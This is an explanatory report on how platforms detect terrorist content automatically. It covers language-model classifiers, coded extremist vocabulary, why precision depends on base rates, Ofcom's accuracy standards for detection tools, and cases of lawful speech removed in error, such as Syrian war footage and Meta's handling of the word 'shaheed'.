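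When the prompt gave only short definitions of the labels, the models flagged too much. When Majumdar and colleagues added the detailed policy rules and exceptions, the number of flagged posts fell by roughly half. Giving the models past decisions as examples worked about as well as giving them the rules, but the commercial models then cost about three times as much and took about three times as long.

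Cost is one reason platforms still use smaller classifiers. In the Bluesky test, running Gemini 3.5 on all 4,000 posts cost up to $49, or about 1.2 cents a post. At that price, the hypothetical network with a million posts a day would pay about $12,000 a day. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) explains that the company uses small, fast classifiers to decide which items its own policy-reading model should examine. Prohibited posts that the first classifier misses never reach the better model.

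Labelled examples can still be worth the effort. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform its policy-reading model. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), which tested how well models sort descriptions of attacks by type, suggests one reason. It used the F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR ÷ (P + R). At identifying bombings, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.95 without examples, almost equalling the 0.96 of fine-tuned models. On attacks that human coders had labelled "Unknown", the language models scored below 0.1 and the best fine-tuned model scored 0.65. The fine-tuned models had learned from examples how the coders used that label. Moderators probably also develop habits that their written policy does not record, and a model that receives only the policy will miss them.

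### Images, sound and account behaviour

Software needs image recognition to find the flag in the new photograph. To train a logo detector, developers mark where a group's emblem appears in many pictures, and a neural network learns which patterns of pixels make it up. The training pictures need to show the emblem at different sizes and angles and in poor light. The software can still miss a flag that is folded or has someone standing in front of it. As with a hash match, a correctly detected flag could come from propaganda or from a news report. The models in the Bluesky test processed images and text together, so they could take into account a caption that condemned the group.

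A platform can assess a video by classifying selected frames and converting speech to text for a language model to assess. Other classifiers work on the sound itself and can learn to recognise gunfire or a group's songs. Mistakes carry over from one stage to the next, so if the speech software transcribes a group's name wrongly, the language model may find nothing to flag.

An account's behaviour can provide evidence that the post itself lacks. Macdonald and colleagues mention unusually heavy posting and the use of unrelated trending hashtags as signs that an account may be spreading terrorist material. Platforms also look for banned users who return under new names, and map links between accounts so they can remove whole networks at once. In June 2020 Facebook removed 220 accounts, 106 groups, 28 pages and 95 Instagram accounts connected with the violent anti-government "boogaloo" movement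 in the United States.

The account that posted the first Brigade appeal had a history of similar posts, but a new account has no history to check. Links between accounts can mislead, because journalists and researchers follow extremists for their work.

In a technical trial published in 2023, GIFCT tested whether combining several weak signals would make it easier to find early signs of a terrorist attack in public posts. Its staff drew up three sets of terms, covering extremist groups and their slogans, mass violence, and immediacy (such as "breaking"). In March and April 2022 they collected 82,440 posts from social media, news sites, blogs and the dark web. They kept only the 1,078 posts that contained at least one term from each set.

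Of 511 news items containing a term linked to white supremacy, about 18% concerned a relevant incident or threat, and most of these covered arrests and court cases after the event. The abbreviation for one neo-Nazi group also stands for all-wheel drive, so the search returned car reviews, including one that described a car "bombing" along a road. It also returned sports reports that called players "explosive". The trial search found four of the ten Islamist incidents that GIFCT had separately told its members about in that period. Combining the lists removed many false alarms but did not improve recall.

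The trial is now mainly of historical interest, because a current language model could easily tell a car review from a threat. But people who can check the results are still needed. GIFCT searched with mostly English and Arabic terms and got posts in more than 54 languages, many of which its staff could not read.

### Coded language

Extremist communities invent words and give ordinary words second meanings, partly to show who belongs and partly to keep outsiders from understanding. In *IYKYK* (2025), De Kock, Talat and colleagues tested eight language models on six tasks involving such language. They collected 19.4 million posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and Incels, a misogynist one. Specialists who had researched the two groups then judged 3,050 candidate words from each forum, and identified 399 as in-group language on Stormfront and 1,401 on Incels.

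Researchers tested how well seven general-purpose models could identify the in-group words without further training. The best achieved an F1 score of 80.0% for Incels and 64.4% for Stormfront. Incels was easier partly because its users build new words from a small set of familiar parts. When the researchers left out words with the most common parts, the best score for Incels fell to 71.0%.

One model, Llama 3.3, also had to explain what words meant. It correctly explained 44.7% of the Incels words when given only a general definition of in-group language, and 90.3% when given fuller instructions and ten posts containing each word. With ten posts per word, it explained only 73.5% of the Stormfront words, probably because that forum relies more on acronyms and symbols, which readers cannot work out from the rest of a sentence.

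When the task was to identify in-group words, the same example posts generally raised recall but lowered precision, so the models also labelled more ordinary words as extremist. De Kock and colleagues suggest this happened because the prompt revealed that the posts came from an extremist forum. A moderation system that receives information about an account could similarly treat harmless remarks as suspicious because of who wrote them.

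The researchers first trained the eighth model, a smaller transformer, to predict hidden words in about nine million posts from each forum, a process called domain adaptation. They then trained it to classify a separate set of labelled texts. In the best case, the average F1 score across six levels of radicalisation rose from 56.9% to 62.1%. That version was adapted using only Incels posts, even though the labelled texts were mostly jihadist and far-right, and was also trained to predict the writer's ideology. Improvements were smaller in French because the forum posts were mainly in English.

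All the models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may well score higher. They will still have to process words that users coined after their training ended. Supplying example posts helps with such words, but only after somebody has noticed the words and collected examples.

### Why high test scores often do not carry over to platforms

A classifier can do well in a published test but poorly on a platform if the test examples were too easy. Developers need innocent posts for comparison, and those are much easier to collect from official or everyday sources than from heated arguments about terrorism. Ibraheem's non-extremist examples came from news channels, research pages and normal conversation. A classifier can partly separate such material from extremist tweets by its style, so a furious but lawful post about a war would be a harder test.

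The Bluesky study shows how much results depend on the choice of posts. None of the models flagged any of 1,000 posts from verified organisations, such as universities and news outlets. Under the same policy, Gemini 3.5 had a precision of 88% on posts that Bluesky had already labelled, most of which broke the rules, but 55% on the random sample.

Labels can also contain errors that the test score does not reveal. Some researchers collect posts from accounts that openly support a terrorist group and count all of them as terrorist content. Supporters also post about football and the weather, so somebody has to remove those posts. According to Macdonald and colleagues, researchers often check such data only partly or not at all. The classifier may then learn to recognise the authors or their dialect, and if the test data contain the same errors, this will raise its score. Searching by keyword,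 meanwhile, misses supporters who avoid the expected words. Few outsiders can find these faults because researchers and companies rarely publish their training data.

Many datasets also cover only one group or language. The classifier that the UK Home Office unveiled in 2018, for example, was designed for Islamic State videos, so little can be inferred from its results about far-right material. Earlier enforcement can further limit what developers can collect. In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) searched 200,000 documents from Dolma, a public collection of text for training language models. Mattheis, a specialist in extremism, read 30 of the documents the software flagged and found no jihadist texts. The researchers suggest that platforms may already have removed jihadist material under rules based on terrorist lists.

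That study also gives an idea of how policy-reading models perform on ordinary web text, although it looked for extremism, which is broader than terrorist content. It used four mid-sized models, mostly older or smaller than the best available. Under the British government's definition of extremism, Llama 3.3 flagged 587 documents and Gemma 4 only 195. Mattheis read 30 documents that had passed checks by Gemma 4 and then GPT-4o mini, and judged ten of them to be extremist. Six others were hate speech without an extremist narrative, and four were news articles. The sample is small, but the contrast with the Christchurch Call Foundation's perfect precision suggests that a carefully assembled test can make the task look easier than it is.

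Language and events also change after developers collect their data. Macdonald and colleagues give the example of a town under a terrorist group's control. The town's name may be a useful sign of propaganda until the group loses control and residents and reporters begin to use the name in other contexts. Companies can retrain their classifiers on recent posts. If they do so automatically, the changes reach users before anyone has checked them, and a classifier that learns from its own past removals may repeat its mistakes.

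### Propaganda made with AI

Generative AI makes it easier to produce new material. A supporter can use a model to rewrite a statement a hundred times or create a new poster for every account. Text matching may miss the rewritten statements, and each new poster needs its own hash. Classifiers should work better because they assess an item's content. A platform does not necessarily need to know whether a machine made the poster, since many lawful posts are also machine-made and a call for violence is unacceptable even if a person wrote it.

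An experiment with political propaganda, not terrorist material, suggests that a detector's accuracy depends on which AI model wrote the text. In *When Agents Persuade* (2026), a detector identified 99% of propaganda articles by GPT-4o and by Mistral 3, but 77% of those by Llama 3.1. It also wrongly flagged 24.5% of Mistral's ordinary articles, 14.4% of Llama's and none of GPT-4o's. The Llama articles it wrongly flagged used more persuasion techniques on average than the ones it classified correctly, so lawful but passionate political writing may be more likely to be wrongly flagged. The models that wrote these articles are no longer the most capable, and the detector might do better or worse with newer ones.

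The amount of AI-generated terrorist propaganda is uncertain. GIFCT's published figures do not show how many items in its database are AI-generated. Any count would also need a rule for mixed cases, such as a human-written speech that a supporter has translated with AI.

Macdonald and colleagues suggest using the same technology to generate artificial examples that fill gaps in a classifier's training data, for instance where a company has few posts in a particular language. The differences between GPT-4o, Llama and Mistral are a reason to test such a classifier on real posts too, because it might have learned patterns specific to the model that generated its examples.

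## How accurate is automated detection of terrorist content?

In February 2018 the British government announced a classifier for Islamic State videos and published unusually precise accuracy figures. According to the Home Office's *New technology revealed to help fight terrorist content online*, the tool could detect 94% of the group's propaganda "with 99.995% accuracy", and a person would need to check only 50 of a million randomly selected videos. The private company ASI Data Science built it with £600,000 of public money and trained it on more than 1,000 Islamic State videos. The technology is now eight years old, but its figures are still useful for learning how to interpret accuracy claims.

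Part of the claim was wrong. Channel 4 FactCheck's *The government is fighting ISIS online but could it censor journalists* reports that the Home Office and ASI later admitted the 50 were only the innocent videos the tool would flag by mistake. Reviewers would also have to watch all the genuine propaganda it flagged, because they could not tell the two apart beforehand. So the tool had a recall of 94% and a false positive rate of 50 in a million, or 0.005%.

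### Why most flags can be wrong

The tool's precision, meaning the share of flagged videos that are propaganda, depends on how common propaganda is among the videos it scans. If 10 videos in a million are propaganda, the tool catches about 9 of them and wrongly flags 50 others, so its precision is about 16%. If 100 in a million are propaganda, it catches 94 and again wrongly flags 50 others, so its precision rises to 65%.

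For a recall *r*, a false positive rate *f* and a base rate *b*, the formula is:

precision = (*r* × *b*) ÷ (*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

The table applies it to a million videos, with recall fixed at 94%.

| Genuine videos per million | False positive rate | Genuine videos caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005% | 9 | 50 | 16% |
| 100 | 0.005% | 94 | 50 | 65% |
| 10 | 1% | 9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
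| 10,000 | 0.005% | 9,400 | 50 | 99.5% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9,400 | 9,900 | 49% |

If 10 videos in a million are terrorist propaganda, a tool with a false positive rate of 1% produces more than 1,000 false alarms for each one it finds. The same tool does far better in the last row, where one video in 100 is propaganda. A platform might reach that level by scanning only uploads from accounts connected with channels it has already closed for spreading propaganda. It would then miss propaganda posted by other accounts, and it would subject journalists and researchers who follow such channels to more scrutiny than other users.

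The innocent videos in a selected stream are also likely to be harder to judge. The Home Office's false positive rate came from a random sample of videos, most of which probably looked nothing like propaganda. ASI had tested the tool on examples likely to trick it, but John Gibson of ASI did not know whether the tool flagged footage of the Syrian war more often than other videos when Channel 4 FactCheck asked him. If 1,000 of the million videos showed the war and all 50 false alarms were among them, the false positive rate for war footage would be 5%, a thousand times the overall rate.

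The recall figure has a similar limitation. Gibson explained that ASI had concentrated on a "canon" of official or quasi-official videos from Islamic State's media agencies, and suggested that this canon might not include homemade videos by individual supporters. A tool could catch 94% of the canon but a much smaller share of the homemade videos.

Showing that a tool has a very low false positive rate also takes a lot of testing. If a tool wrongly flags none of *n* randomly chosen innocent videos, developers can be 95% confident only that its true false positive rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. To show a rate below 0.005%, they would need to test about 60,000 such videos without a false alarm.

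In statistics, accuracy is the share of all items that a tool classifies correctly, which can be misleading here because nearly all items are innocent. If 10 videos in a million were terrorist videos, a program that never flagged anything would be 99.999% accurate, which is higher than the Home Office's 99.995%. Ofcom's *Technology Notices to deal with terrorism content and/or CSEA content* (2024), a consultation by the UK's communications regulator, gives a similar example with 100 items, five of them illegal. A tool that finds all five but wrongly flags ten others is 90% accurate, while one that flags nothing is 95% accurate.

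### What platform figures show

Facebook removed 56 million items of terrorist propaganda in 2022. If its proactive rate of roughly 98% applied to all of them, the company found almost 55 million before users reported them, and users reported about 1.1 million first. Software therefore finds most of the propaganda removed on a service of that size, and waiting for users to report it would leave much of it up for longer.

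The proactive rate does not measure accuracy, and it can rise when a system gets worse. If a platform's software removes 9,800 posts and the company removes another 200 after users report them, the rate is 98%. If the company then lowers the software's threshold and it removes 10,000 more posts, none of them terrorist content, the rate rises to 99%. The rate would also rise if users stopped reporting posts.

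Removal totals are just as hard to interpret. A company may remove more items because supporters posted more, because its software improved, because it widened its rules, or because users re-uploaded one video thousands of times. Removals could fall because propaganda has moved to another service or because the software has stopped detecting it.

Successful appeals provide some evidence of mistakes, since each one usually means that the company has changed its mind about a post. But the reversal rate depends on whether the company divides by all removals or only by those appealed. If a platform removes a million items, users appeal against 20,000 of the removals, and it restores 5,000, it has reversed 0.5% of all removals and 25% of those appealed. Neither percentage is the error rate. The 25% may be too high, because people with a good case are probably more likely to appeal. But 0.5% is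 likely to be too low, because many people never appeal. They may not know how, may be unable to write in a language the company handles well, or may fear drawing attention to themselves over a terrorism allegation. A reviewer can also repeat the original mistake and reject a justified appeal.

Companies publish these figures voluntarily, but the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. An indicator calculated from successful appeals has the same weakness as appeal figures. An average across all types of content can also hide a high error rate for terrorist content. For example, if 99% of automatic removals are for spam, with an error rate of 1%, and the rest are for terrorist content, with an error rate of 30%, the overall error rate is only about 1.3%.

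A company could measure its precision much better by having people who did not make the original decisions review a random sample of its removals. If they checked 1,000 and judged 50 to be wrong, the estimated error rate would be 5%, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. The sample would have to include removals that nobody appealed, and the company would have to keep the removed posts long enough for the reviewers to check them.

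### Why nobody knows how much software misses

Recall is far harder to measure than precision, because the missed posts are scattered among everything the software did not flag. In the Home Office example, with 100 terrorist videos in a million, the tool misses six. Reviewers randomly sampling the unflagged videos would have to watch about 167,000, on average, to find one of them. At a minute each, that is well over a year of full-time work for one person. A single missed video would give only a very rough estimate of recall, so the company would need to find dozens.

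A platform can reduce the work of estimating how much terrorist content its software misses by sampling unevenly. Reviewers could check one in ten of the posts that scored just below the threshold, which are more likely to be terrorist content, and one in 10,000 of those that scored near zero, then weight the results to represent the whole platform. This works well for near misses but badly for material the software does not recognise at all, such as an appeal for an obscure group, because that material scores near zero and such a small sample will rarely include it.

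User reports provide another way to measure recall. If users report 100 terrorist videos and the software would have flagged 80 of them, its recall on that set is 80%. However, users mostly report what they see and recognise, so the set will contain too many obvious videos and too few from channels followed only by sympathisers. Users also cannot report videos that the software blocks at upload. To avoid this problem, a company would have to let the software score videos without removing them, and few companies would want to leave footage of a killing online.

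A published recall figure is almost always the share of terrorist content that a tool found in an assembled test set. It can help in comparing two tools on the same set, or in finding out which groups and languages a tool handles badly, but it doesn't measure what share of the terrorist content on a platform the company finds.

### How far human review corrects the errors

Some companies deliberately accept low precision. In responses to Ofcom, several said they set their tools to produce either few false alarms or few misses, depending on what happened after detection. Some considered a tool with many false alarms "accurate" if it found nearly everything it was meant to find and people checked its results.

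How well human review works depends heavily on how many innocent items reach the reviewers. Suppose good reviewers correctly confirm 90% of genuine propaganda and wrongly confirm 5% of innocent videos. With the Home Office tool and 10 genuine videos in a million, the platform would remove about eight or nine genuine videos and two or three innocent ones. Review would raise precision from 16% to 77% but lower recall from 94% to 85%. If the false positive rate were 1%, the same reviewers would approve the removal of 500 innocent videos and the same eight or nine genuine ones, so precision would still be below 2% even though a person had checked every removal.

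The reviewers' workload differs just as much. If the platform receives a million videos a day and each review takes two minutes, 59 flags take about two hours to review. The 10,000 flags from the less precise tool take about 330 hours, or a day's work for nearly 50 people. A company with only ten reviewers must hurry the reviews, leave a backlog or raise the threshold for flagging. Hurried reviewers will probably misjudge more than 5% of the innocent videos they check.

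Reviewers may also show automation bias, the tendency to give a computer's recommendation too much weight, especially when tired or uncertain. If high scores led reviewers to wrongly confirm 30% of innocent videos as terrorist content instead of 5%, precision after review with the Home Office tool would fall from 77% to 36%. Conversely, reviewers who have dismissed hundreds of false alarms in a row may dismiss a genuine terrorist video. A company can reduce both problems by hiding the score until the reviewer has decided, having two people review some items separately, and measuring reviewers' errors by mixing in items whose correct label it already knows.

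Local knowledge is harder to supply. Eliot Higgins, who founded the investigative website Bellingcat, told Channel 4 FactCheck that only people who understood the situation on the ground in Syria could tell some armed groups' videos apart. A reviewer who doesn't know the language has to rely on a translation, which may lose irony or the name of a minor faction. That leaves the reviewer little basis for disagreeing with the software. Errors are likely to be most common in the languages and regions for which the company has the fewest qualified reviewers.

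Developers also use human judgement to measure their tools' accuracy, and Ofcom notes that people may dispute the labels on test items. If two qualified reviewers disagree about one item in ten, a tool that agrees with one of them 95% of the time has partly learned that person's opinions. Publishing how often reviewers agree with each other would help outsiders interpret such a score.

### The UK's attempt to define "accurate enough"

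Under Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom can require a service to use a particular tool against public terrorist content, but only if the tool has met minimum standards of accuracy. The act does not define accuracy. Ofcom consulted on a definition in December 2024 and sent its advice to the government in May 2026. Following that advice, the government published *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* on 4 September 2026. The standards also cover child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA).

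Ofcom decided against setting a pass mark for these tools, such as the 95% precision and 75% recall its consultation gives as an example. When Ofcom assesses a tool, it does not yet know which service will use it or whether people will check the results. It would also need separate pass marks for many combinations of technology, harm and setting, and there is no agreement among developers or experts on what they should be. Results also vary with the test data, so a tool might reach 75% precision on one dataset and much less on another.

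The base-rate calculation supports that last objection, since the Home Office tool's precision was 16% or 65% depending only on how common propaganda was. The objection is weaker against a limit on the false positive rate, which doesn't depend on the base rate. The measured rate would still depend on which innocent items were in the test, but Ofcom could have specified those.

Ofcom instead recommended an audit of the developer's evidence. The draft standards in Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) set objectives under four principles: technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability. The developer answers questions about each objective and receives five points for robust and comprehensive evidence, one point for evidence with notable limitations, and none for missing or misleading evidence. Ofcom, or a body it appoints, then converts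 the points into scores out of 100. To pass, a tool needs:

- at least 80 for the objective on performance metrics;
- at least 40 for every other objective;
- at least 60 for each principle;
- at least 60 overall, with maintainability counting for 10% and each of the other principles for 30%.

The last requirement is redundant, because a tool that scores at least 60 on every principle must average at least 60. It mattered in the 2024 proposal, which required only 50 on each principle. The other pass marks are stricter than they may look. A developer whose evidence had notable limitations on every question would earn one point out of five for each, a score of 20. To reach 80 on performance metrics, a developer would need full marks on at least four of the five illustrative questions Ofcom has published.

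A score of 80 measures the quality of the evidence about a tool, not the percentage of its decisions that are correct. The developer must report the false positive rate, show that the tool can detect the relevant content and explain why the results make it suitable for its intended setting. However, the draft contains no maximum error rate. A thoroughly documented tool with a false positive rate of 1% could pass if its developer made a convincing case that it suited its setting, such as a selected stream with human review.

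Developers still need more than their own claims to score well in the audit. To get full marks on the main performance question in Ofcom's illustrative list, a developer needs independently verified results from large and varied tests, with false positives broken down by language and type of content where relevant. Another question covers where errors are more common and what the developer has done about them. If the Home Office tool had gone through this process, ASI would have faced pressure to find out how often the tool flagged footage from Syria.

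Ofcom had also considered a second stage, in which it or another body would run competing tools on the same data and accredit those that did best. The planned measures included precision, recall and the false positive rate. Most of the data would have been innocent, with extra "near-neighbour" items that resemble illegal ones. Ofcom's example is religious material, which can resemble some terrorist content. Adding these items would have exposed errors that would be missed in a random sample.

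Ofcom's test would not have shown how a tool performs on a live platform. Ofcom expected to include more illegal material than a platform would normally contain, since otherwise the tools would have very little to detect. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 test items are terrorist content and a tool has a recall of 94% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 940 terrorist items and 90 innocent ones, a precision of 91%. On a platform with 10 terrorist items per million, the same tool has a precision of 0.1%. Ranking tools against each other would also allow the best of a poor group to pass.

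In May 2026, Ofcom rejected mandatory independent testing "for now" over legal, technical and cost concerns, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). Ofcom's stated reasons include the expense to developers and to the regulator, and the risk that cost and complexity would discourage developers from applying. Applying is voluntary, so if few developers applied, Ofcom would have few tools to choose from.

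Several organisations that responded to the consultation wanted firmer tests. The National Crime Agency asked for test datasets with a stated ratio of illegal to innocent material. Videntifier, which makes matching software, proposed that developers of such tools report results on named industry databases or a standard test set. X wanted ongoing evaluation, including on its own platform. Google asked for flexibility in which measurements to submit and warned that giving outsiders details of detection systems could help people evade them. Civil liberties groups, including Big Brother Watch and the Open Rights Group, called for a human rights assessment as part of accreditation.

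Ofcom replied to the requests for common test data that it would have no straightforward way to know whether developers had run the tests honestly, without artificially improving the results. That is a fair objection to letting developers run the tests themselves, but it is also an argument for having someone else run them. The same objection applies to the evidence that developers submit for the audit, unless an independent body has verified it.

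Ofcom argued that it could properly judge a tool's human rights implications and its performance on a particular service only once it knew where the tool would run. Before requiring a service to use a tool, Ofcom would look at the tool's false positive rate and consider a compatibility test for that service. Ofcom's *Legal framework, impact assessment and glossary* adds that the regulator must weigh the effects on lawful expression and the availability of journalism. Accreditation therefore makes a tool eligible but is not official approval.

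The three kinds of assessment would produce different information:

| Assessment | What it would reveal | What it would leave unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of the developer's evidence | How thoroughly the developer tested the tool, where it fails and how the developer maintains it | How it compares with rival tools on the same material |
| Independent test on common data | Each tool's recall and false positive rate on the same items, including innocent look-alikes | Precision and workload on a real platform, and performance on new groups or events |
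| Trial on the service itself | How many flags the tool produces there and, after review, how many are right | How much it misses, unless reviewers also sample unflagged posts |

A trial would be the most informative of the three for the users of a particular service, but Ofcom has promised only to consider whether one is appropriate. The service could run the tool for a few weeks without letting it remove anything, and have reviewers who know the relevant languages check a random sample of its flags. If only 16% were terrorist content, Ofcom would know before the tool removed any posts.

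## Whose lawful speech is removed by mistake?

Journalists, activists and people who live near armed groups are especially likely to have lawful posts removed, because they discuss the same events and share the same pictures as the groups' supporters. Some of these removals are errors under the platform's own rules. In other cases, the software applies the rules correctly, but the rules prohibit lawful speech.

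Suppose an armed group posts a video of its fighters taking a village, which also shows its commander giving a speech and a prisoner it is holding. A supporter reposts the video to celebrate. A television station uses it to report that the village has fallen, a comedian to mock the speech, and the prisoner's sister to condemn his captors. A war crimes investigator wants it because it shows the prisoner alive. Software that analyses only the file gives all of these posts the same score. If supporters made 60 of 100 posts, the platform can leave them all up and miss those 60, or remove them all and wrongly remove the other 40. Training the software further would not help, because the file doesn't contain the information that distinguishes the posts.

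Captions supply some of that information, but this helps only if the rules take them into account. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, a Facebook user shared a video of the group apparently abducting several people. The caption condemned the attack and asked others to share the video so that everyone could see the tragedy. Meta removed it under its terrorism policy, according to the company's *Hostages Kidnapped from Israel* (2023).

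At first Meta banned all footage showing visible victims at the moment of the attack. The Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds to review its decisions, agreed with the initial ban because it protected hostages' safety and dignity, but found that Meta should have adapted the rule sooner. Around 20 October Meta began to allow such footage, but only from accounts on its "cross-check" lists, whose posts get extra review before removal. Other users had to wait until 16 November.

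### War footage from Syria

In 2017 YouTube began using machine learning to find videos that broke its rules, and channels documenting the war in Syria started to disappear. The Syrian Archive, a group founded in 2014 to preserve evidence of crimes by all sides, checked around 900 groups and individuals. Its co-founder Hadi al-Khatib told The New Arab that some 180 channels connected with Syria had closed since June. YouTube worked with the group to reinstate about 20 of them, restoring some 400,000 videos, and was still considering another 150,000. The restored channels averaged about 20,000 videos each, so closing one channel could remove years of footage.

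YouTube's software erased the channel of Al-Mutez Billah, a citizen journalist who had published footage of air strikes and jihadist takeovers. The Star's *Activists in race to save digital trace of Syria war* (2021) reports that Islamic State had executed him for this work three years earlier, and that the channel could not be restored because he was dead.

The Archive measures losses by comparing the videos on its own servers with those still online. Rudaw reported that almost a quarter of the collection was missing from YouTube in March 2021, even though the Archive had helped restore more than 650,000 videos since 2017.

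The comparison shows that a video is gone, but not why. Some people may have deleted their own videos, and a collection that covers all sides of the war probably includes some real propaganda. False reports may also have led to some removals. The Columbia Journalism Review describes pro-government forces incorrectly flagging videos in the hope that platforms would remove them. However, the figures also leave out any video that disappeared before the Archive could copy it.

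In 2020 YouTube restored 17 videos by an activist named Razzouk after a news agency asked about them, and said it sometimes made wrong decisions because of the volume of uploads, according to Sight Magazine. A few months earlier, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter had warned that they might wrongly remove more posts because staff were away from their offices during the pandemic and software was making more of the decisions, the Taipei Times (2020) reported.

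Investigators do use such footage. In August 2017 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant over war crimes in Libya that relied mostly on videos and social media posts, according to VOX-Pol's *Vital Human Rights Evidence in Syria is Disappearing from YouTube*. The Syrian Archive had found some of the videos, according to *Documentation of War Crimes Disappeared by Automated Tools*, from the digital rights group EFF. But a warrant is an early step in a prosecution, and in 2021 The Star still wrote only that social media evidence might one day play a role in Syrian cases. The archivists' totals measure potential evidence and don't show how many cases collapsed for lack of it.

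### Arabic and Hebrew posts in May 2021

In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem escalated into eleven days of fighting between Israel and Hamas. Many Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were suppressing their posts, and the Oversight Board called for an independent study of whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias. Meta commissioned the study from BSR, the consultancy that also assessed GIFCT's database.

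Between September 2021 and April 2022, BSR interviewed Meta's staff and people affected by its decisions, examined internal data on Arabic and Hebrew cases, and reviewed individual removals and account restrictions. Nobody knew how much prohibited content people in Israel and Palestine had posted, so BSR could not compare the actual removal rate with a correct one. BSR also judged that Meta's data were not good enough to publish in detail. Its September 2022 report therefore describes which errors were more common but gives few figures.

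BSR found wrongful removals and missed violations in both Arabic and Hebrew. Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, and its software detected potentially prohibited posts at a much higher rate in Arabic. Meta more often left prohibited posts up in Hebrew. The per-user comparison adjusts for the number of users in each language but not for what they posted. If Arabic speakers mentioned Hamas ten times as often, they would probably have lost more lawful posts even if the software was equally accurate in both languages. BSR acknowledged that it had no data on differences in how often the two groups broke the rules.

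It concluded overall that Meta had harmed Palestinians' freedom of expression and their ability to share what was happening to them. It found no intentional bias in the company or among individual employees, but it did find several kinds of unintentional bias, in which apparently neutral rules and systems affected Palestinians and Arabic speakers differently.

Meta's penalties made the effects of these errors worse. The company treated breaches of its terrorism policy as more severe than incitement to violence, so a journalist whose report it mistook for praise of Hamas could face longer restrictions than someone who had called for an attack. If the journalist did not appeal, the penalty point, or "strike", stayed on the account.

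BSR made 21 recommendations. Meta accepted ten, accepted four in part, agreed to study six and declined one, which was to fund public research into how counterterrorism law should apply to social media. Lawfare reports that Meta preferred to rely on its own lawyers. In its final update, Meta (2025) counts 16 recommendations as fully implemented. That total is generous because it includes four that Meta says it had completed by September 2022, and its definition of "complete" covers partial implementation of what it promised.

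The most important practical change came in November 2024, when Meta began sending Arabic posts to the reviewers most likely to understand the dialect. Meta expects this to reduce errors, but its update gives no error rates from before or after the change. Citing competing priorities, Meta dropped two other proposals, to tell users more precisely how a post broke the rules and to track how common attacks on particular groups are, such as antisemitic or Islamophobic posts.

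BSR had also asked for figures on government requests to review posts under Meta's own rules, including requests from Israel's State Attorney's Office. In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta closed a similar recommendation from the Oversight Board, pointing to figures for EU countries and Türkiye.

*Who Should Set the Standards?* (Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen, 2025) later examined 448 Arabic posts that Facebook had removed, most of them about the conflict. Ten Arab readers assessed each post. About 60% of the readers saw no breach of Facebook's rules, and 71% thought the posts needed no moderation. Users supplied the posts and probably chose ones they considered wrongly removed, so 60% is not Facebook's error rate. The result does show that Facebook and many of its Arab users understood the rules differently.

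### The word "shaheed"

The Arabic word "shaheed" is usually translated as "martyr", but people also use it for victims of violence, soldiers and those who die in accidents. New Zealand's government used the plural for the people killed in the Christchurch mosques. Until 2024 Meta removed every post it found that applied the word to someone on its list of dangerous individuals, even in a news report. The company believed that "shaheed" accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase.

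Meta began reconsidering the ban in 2020, could not agree on a replacement and asked the Oversight Board for advice in February 2023. The Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”*, published in March 2024, found the ban disproportionate. The ban would remove posts such as a government's announcement of a listed person's death, a human rights defender's criticism of a summary execution, and a complaint about the state of a road named after someone on the list.

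After October 2023, the Board commissioned a study of more than 12,000 public posts containing the word. Only two supported Hamas, and nearly all the others described Palestinian casualties without mentioning any listed person or group. The study is weak evidence about posts the ban covered, because most of the posts in the sample fell outside the ban and the sample could not include posts Meta had already removed. It does show how common the word is in ordinary mourning.

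The Board recommended that Meta remove such posts only if they broke another rule or contained one of three signals of violence:

- a picture of a weapon;
- a statement of intent to carry or use a weapon, or a call to do so;
- a reference to an attack or other event on Meta's list.

Even then, Meta should allow news reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation.

A minority of the Board disagreed. Some wanted to keep the ban because terrorist groups use the word to glorify attackers, which can help them recruit. Others thought there was too little data on either the harm or the wrongful removals, and preferred to err on the side of safety. *Shaheed*, by CyberWell, an organisation that monitors antisemitism online, also opposed a looser rule, warning that it would leave prohibited content up. The Board found no research showing that use of the word caused violence, although it acknowledged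 individual cases linking a desire for martyrdom to violent acts.

Meta tested the proposal on real posts and accepted it in July 2024. Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024) reports that the three signals, together with its other rules, caught the most potentially harmful content. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) compares March to August 2024 with October 2024 to April 2025, using a sample of 31,498 posts. The number of daily posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5% between the two periods.

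One would expect an increase if Meta was removing fewer posts. But the Board had no comparison group, and news from Gaza, Lebanon and Syria could also have made the word more common. The figure covers every use of "shaheed", so it cannot show how many of the additional posts were about people on Meta's list.

### Posts from the fall of Assad

The Oversight Board's *Posts Sharing Speeches in Syrian Conflict* (October 2025) covers two posts that Meta removed during the offensive that brought down Bashar al-Assad. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), which was then on Meta's list of dangerous organisations, led the offensive. On 28 November 2024, a user who identified as a journalist posted an HTS commander's speech. Meta removed it within 15 minutes, after almost 5,000 views. On 7 December, the day before HTS entered Damascus, another page published a photograph of the group's leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa,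 with an extract from a speech urging his fighters on to the city. Software removed that post within minutes.

The Board agreed with Meta that both posts broke the rules, because they relayed a listed group's calls for violence without a clear sign that the users were reporting on or discussing them. A majority still decided that Meta should have allowed the posts as newsworthy, because Assad's government censored the press, Syrians needed to know where the fighting was heading, and the posts were unlikely to cause more violence. The minority said the posts contained orders to kill, with no commentary and little information that could keep civilians safe.

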